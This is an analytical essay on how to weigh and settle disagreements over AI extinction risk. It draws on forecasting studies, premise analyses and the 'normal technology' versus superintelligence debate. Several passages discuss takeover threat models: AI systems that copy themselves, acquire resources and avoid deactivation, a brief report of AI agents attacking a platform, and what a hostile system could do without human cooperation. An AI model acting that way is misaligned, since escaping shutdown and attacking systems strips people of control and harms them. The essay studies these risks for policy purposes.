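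Some proposals would give such estimates legal force. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that reached the cap every month would create a risk of about 11% a year, which is enormous by Price's standard. The cap could also shut a company down because of an estimate that other competent assessors reject. If two assessors differed by a factor of eight, as the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians do, one might put the monthly risk at 0.5% and the other at 4%.

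*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because the risks are so hard to estimate. It also warns that thresholds may encourage people to produce artificially low estimates. Using thresholds only to inform decisions is a sensible compromise for now, though officials then have to explain why they followed the estimate in one case and not in another.

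### Investigating, insuring and believing

People who argue about the extinction claim often have different decisions in mind: whether it deserves research, whether it justifies precautions, or whether to believe it. The table applies the standard for each decision to the two medians, using the measure with a threshold of 0.5%.

| Verdict | What it requires | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Affordable research that could change a decision | Yes | Yes |
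| Worth insuring against | A probability above the threshold for the measure | No | Yes |
| Believed | A probability well above 50%, with evidence to support it | No | No |

Research can be worth paying for even when the lower estimate is probably right. Suppose a government is 90% confident in the 0.38% figure and 10% confident in the 3% figure. Its overall estimate is about 0.64%, so it should buy the measure, for an expected net gain of about 0.28 units. If a study could first reveal which figure was right, the government would buy the measure only if the figure was 3%. It would then have a 10% chance of gaining 5 units, for an expected gain of 0.5 units. The study is therefore worth up to the difference, about 0.22 units, which is more than a fifth of the cost of the measure. A real study would be much less conclusive and so worth less, and it would be worth nothing if the government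 would do the same thing whatever the result.

Precautions need more evidence than research does, and the amount depends on the precaution. The same 3% estimate could justify paying for better monitoring of AI systems but not a worldwide ban, if the ban would cost a hundred times as much and remove only twice as much of the risk. On the earlier figures, such a ban would require an estimate of at least 25%.

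Belief requires the most evidence, and a larger possible loss does not add any. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and supports strong precautions may still believe that humanity will survive, just as an airline passenger fastens a seat belt while believing that the plane will land safely.

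## How each account handles a dispute over catastrophic risk

People who have studied the same arguments about AI still give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If misunderstanding were the only cause, a long enough conversation would resolve the disagreement, and nobody would need a theory of justification. In 2023, a group of researchers arranged a long conversation between the two sides.

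### An eight-week attempt to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

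Participants argued on an online forum and met their opponents on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

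The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, so some of that movement had little to do with the sceptics. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The study can't show how common such deep disagreement is, because the organisers picked people who disagreed.

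The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table uses the study's pseudonyms and shows how a typical pair expected to react.

| | Risk now | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
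|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides would be about 30 percentage points apart if the answer were yes, and about 19 if it were no. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these two outcomes using a probability of yes that fell between the two sides' forecasts, and expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 1 point, or 5%.

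The figure is small partly because coherent people can't expect evidence to move their own credence in a particular direction. By Yael's own forecasts, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. The answer to a question can close most of the gap between two people only if they agree on what each possible answer would imply about the risk but disagree about which answer to expect. For example, Alice might put the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, while both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They would nearly agree by 2031.

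The participants found no question that worked this well for typical pairs, because they also disagreed about what the answers would mean. Ten of the 22 thought explosive growth by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. The median member of each group gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly powerful AI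 would lead to disaster, and whether people could prevent it in the meantime.

### What the arguments rest on

*Why They Disagree* used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two models split each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest and looked for the premises on which they conflicted.

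Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy thinks permanently safe superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a serious failure.

The table covers about 7,500 such pairs. It leaves out definitions, which account for only a few per cent, and counts only root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the pair settled all the others.

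| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Only a fifth are about present facts, although guests mention those more than anything else. If this is right, experiments on present systems will do little to settle the argument unless they also reveal something about causes.

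The method has limits. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but identifying where two arguments conflict is harder than extracting them. Three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to supply. The result fits with the eight-week study, in which people also disagreed mainly about what would happen and why. But that study collected forecasts, so it was unlikely to uncover a conflict of values.

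Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. They removed 45 duplicates, then rejected 78 papers after reading their abstracts and another 29 after reading them in full. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers, looking for unstated assumptions.

They found a fragmented literature with many bold, poorly supported claims. Many authors treated AI as a humanlike rival, and some made consciousness part of their definition of dangerous AI. Few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

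This is a good reason not to trust a claim about extinction just because a journal published it. It is a weaker reason to think the danger is small, because much of the debate takes place in books, reports and blogs, which the review left out. Carlsmith's six premises, for instance, don't require AI to be conscious. The neglect of institutions is more important, since institutions could help stop a dangerous system.

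### Catastrophe by default or normal technology

Institutions are also central to one of the best-known disputes about AI. On one side, Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence built with something like today's methods to kill everyone. Their reason, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, is that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI act in humanity's interests.

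Narayanan and Kapoor take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The writer Derek Thompson notes that in their view it is also normal for a new technology to cause "safety chaos" before regulators catch up, as happened in American coal mining.

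In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that how fast people and organisations change limits how fast AI can transform society. They want alignment to be only one of many kinds of defence against AI's risks.

The two positions could both be right if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what will happen if someone does. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

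They disagree about whether such a break is likely and how much protection human institutions would offer after it. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting systems would make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant.

### The dispute under each account

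A critical realist would say the two sides describe different mechanisms. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how training could give a system goals that nobody intended, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe how human habits and organisations slow a technology's effects. Both mechanisms could operate at once, so the critical realist would investigate which one prevails and under what conditions.

Slow organisations clearly delay the benefits of AI, because a hospital can't use a new system until its staff have learned to trust it, but whether they delay harm is less clear. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need that company to adopt them first. But overpowering humanity would be much harder than attacking one platform, and would probably require factories, laboratories or weapons that people control. A critical realist could therefore study which of these a hostile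 system could use without anyone's cooperation. The answer for present systems may not hold for much stronger ones, and nobody can yet measure how strong either mechanism would be once those exist.

A Bayesian would split the disagreement into separate probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimist gives a 90% chance that AI will go through a loop of self-improvement by 2100, and a 90% chance of extinction if it does. An optimist gives 20% and 2%. If there is no other route to extinction, their overall estimates of extinction risk are 81% and 0.4%. If the loop then happens, those estimates rise to 90% and 2%, and the gap between them widens from 80.6 to 88 percentage points. The two should therefore spend less time debating whether the loop will happen and more on what would follow it.

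But no Bayesian rule determines which prior probabilities the two groups should start with. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group tended to reason from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, while sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Both comparisons have a basis in fact, but neither includes a case of a species building its own successor.

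For a pragmatist, the two sides differ most importantly in what they require before accepting a claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments instead. Both groups in the eight-week study accepted that principle but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. One group thought it extraordinary that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside machines much cleverer than themselves.

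The pragmatist would ask both sides to say what would show that they were wrong, and then look for it together. Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to do this with the *AI 2027* team. Their joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, sets out how the two groups' expectations differ. Kapoor and Narayanan have also started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to gather evidence on self-improvement and on what slows AI's effects. This is sensible, though people who already believe in bottlenecks should let their opponents help choose the questions.

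Narayanan's "unless and until" leaves a difficulty that more research may not remove. Years of ordinary progress would support the normal-technology view of those years, but would provide little evidence about whether a sudden break would follow. They would also do little to test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which concerns only what happens once superintelligence exists. If the break came quickly, neither side would have long to correct a mistake.

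| Account | What the two sides disagree about | What to do next | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical realist | Whether human institutions can hold back a system with unintended goals | Find out what such a system could do without human help | Nobody can measure either force at levels of ability that don't exist yet |
| Bayesian | Starting credences, and how likely extinction is after a break | State in advance how much each possible observation would change their credences | No rule chooses between the starting points |
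| Pragmatist | How much a theoretical argument can establish without a test | Agree on what would count against each view, and investigate together | A sudden break might leave no time for correction |

### Whether opponents should move towards each other

This leaves open what a person should do when an equally thoughtful person disagrees. The philosopher David Christensen imagined two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident. Adam Elga developed this into the view that people should give an equal's opinion the same weight as their own. Thomas Kelly replied that it also matters who reasoned better from the evidence, so the friend who did the sum correctly needn't lose as much confidence.

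The median sceptic and the median concerned participant barely changed their estimates of the risk during the eight-week study. Their groups had some reason to treat each other as equally reliable, because superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the tournament's settled questions. But Elga also pointed out that people who disagree about many connected issues may have no neutral way to judge each other's reliability.

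Rosenberg and colleagues saw signs of this. They asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But if superforecasters became more worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The organisers think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply defer to them.

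A compromise between the two estimates depends on how they are averaged. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 1.7%. Neither figure follows from a theory of AI that either group holds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) include a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

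A more useful calculation starts from the chance that the other side has judged the evidence better. Suppose a sceptic is 95% confident in the 0.12% figure and gives a 5% chance that 20% is the better estimate. Their overall estimate should then be about 1.1%, nine times higher than before. A concerned participant who makes the same concession only drops from 20% to 19%. To stay at 0.12% overall, a sceptic can give at most a 0.6% chance that the other group's figure is the better one, which requires a lot of confidence in their own judgement on a subject where nobody has a track record.

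People have to apply this reasoning with care, or anyone could raise everyone else's estimates by announcing a high one. The weight they give an opponent's figure should depend on whether the opponent has shown good judgement on related questions or has arguments they can't answer. Sceptics who had found a serious flaw in the case for a high risk would be right to raise their estimates very little.

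Agreement among many people is also weaker evidence when they didn't reach their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. If eleven experts become alarmed independently, their agreement multiplies the odds of danger by 2,048. If they all got the view from the same book, it multiplies the odds by little more than 2. The concerned participants came through overlapping networks, and the sceptics had mostly earned their title in the same forecasting contests, so each group's agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent judgements would be.

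Selection weakens the evidence further. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so we would expect those researchers to be worried whether or not the danger is real. Staff at AI companies have also selected themselves, since people who think the work is far too dangerous tend not to apply or, like Coxon, leave. The superforecasters built their reputation on questions about the near future, where predicting little change is often correct. These selection effects make the number of people on each side nearly useless as evidence, though they don't show that any group is wrong. Outsiders therefore have to look at the arguments.

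### Combining the accounts

The three accounts serve different purposes, so a government could use them together. If a regulator were considering stricter monitoring of AI systems, a critical realist would suggest looking for systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, because people couldn't easily correct a system that can do all three. A pragmatist would give high priority to investigating these abilities, since researchers can test for them now and people on both sides of the dispute care about the result.

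A Bayesian would work out what the result would mean for each side. If researchers found these abilities by 2030, the median sceptic in the eight-week study would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, and the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. Suppose the monitoring is worth doing only if the risk is above 0.5%. The sceptic would oppose it today but support it after a positive result, while the concerned participant would support it in either case. After a positive result, the two would therefore agree about the monitoring, although their estimates would still differ by a factor of 25.

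They could therefore agree now on a rule to introduce the monitoring if the test is positive. The sceptic would concede little, because the median sceptic gave a positive result only a 1% chance. The concerned participant would rightly object that the rule leaves people unprotected until the test is positive. Combining the accounts therefore narrows the dispute to whether waiting is safe, which depends on how much warning a positive test would give. Under any of the three accounts, answering that requires evidence about how fast AI systems improve.

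### Whether an ungrounded number is better than none

The accounts conflict most sharply when no past frequency, tested theory or forecasting record supports a probability. A Bayesian would still want to assign one. A critical realist may object that it gives a false impression of stability, because in an open system the chances can change with every election or new training method. A pragmatist would keep the probability only if people reason better with it than without it.

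The eight-week study contains evidence for both sides of this argument. Without numbers, the participants might never have discovered that both groups expected powerful AI this century and gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over a thousand years. But some of the numbers were unstable. The organisers asked what the risk would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on this, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any such deaths.

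Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggest using two figures instead of a single probability in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. They describe a six-sided die with a star that people can see on one side, and possible stars on three others. At least one side in six therefore has a star, and at most four in six do. They call the lower figure belief and the upper figure plausibility, and think the pair is more informative than a single probability when people are mainly ignorant of the facts.

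Someone who thinks each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not would put the chance of rolling a star at about 42%. As with the coin of unknown bias, that figure doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it, while the pair of numbers shows this clearly. But extinction from AI has no sides to count, so people who used the method would have to defend two ungrounded numbers instead of one.

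An official who rejects the monitoring as too costly without giving a number is still acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. But the official needn't claim to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.01%. Often people only need to decide which side of a threshold the risk is on, which can take much less evidence than an exact estimate.

This isn't enough in Blake and Yael's case, because 0.5% falls between their estimates. For that decision, a rough number given with its reasons is better than none, because other people can see what the official assumed and challenge it. It becomes worse than none if the reasons get lost and a minister treats 20% as a scientific measurement. A figure that can drop from 37% to 17% after an hour's thought may justify monitoring that a government can cancel next year, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible measure.
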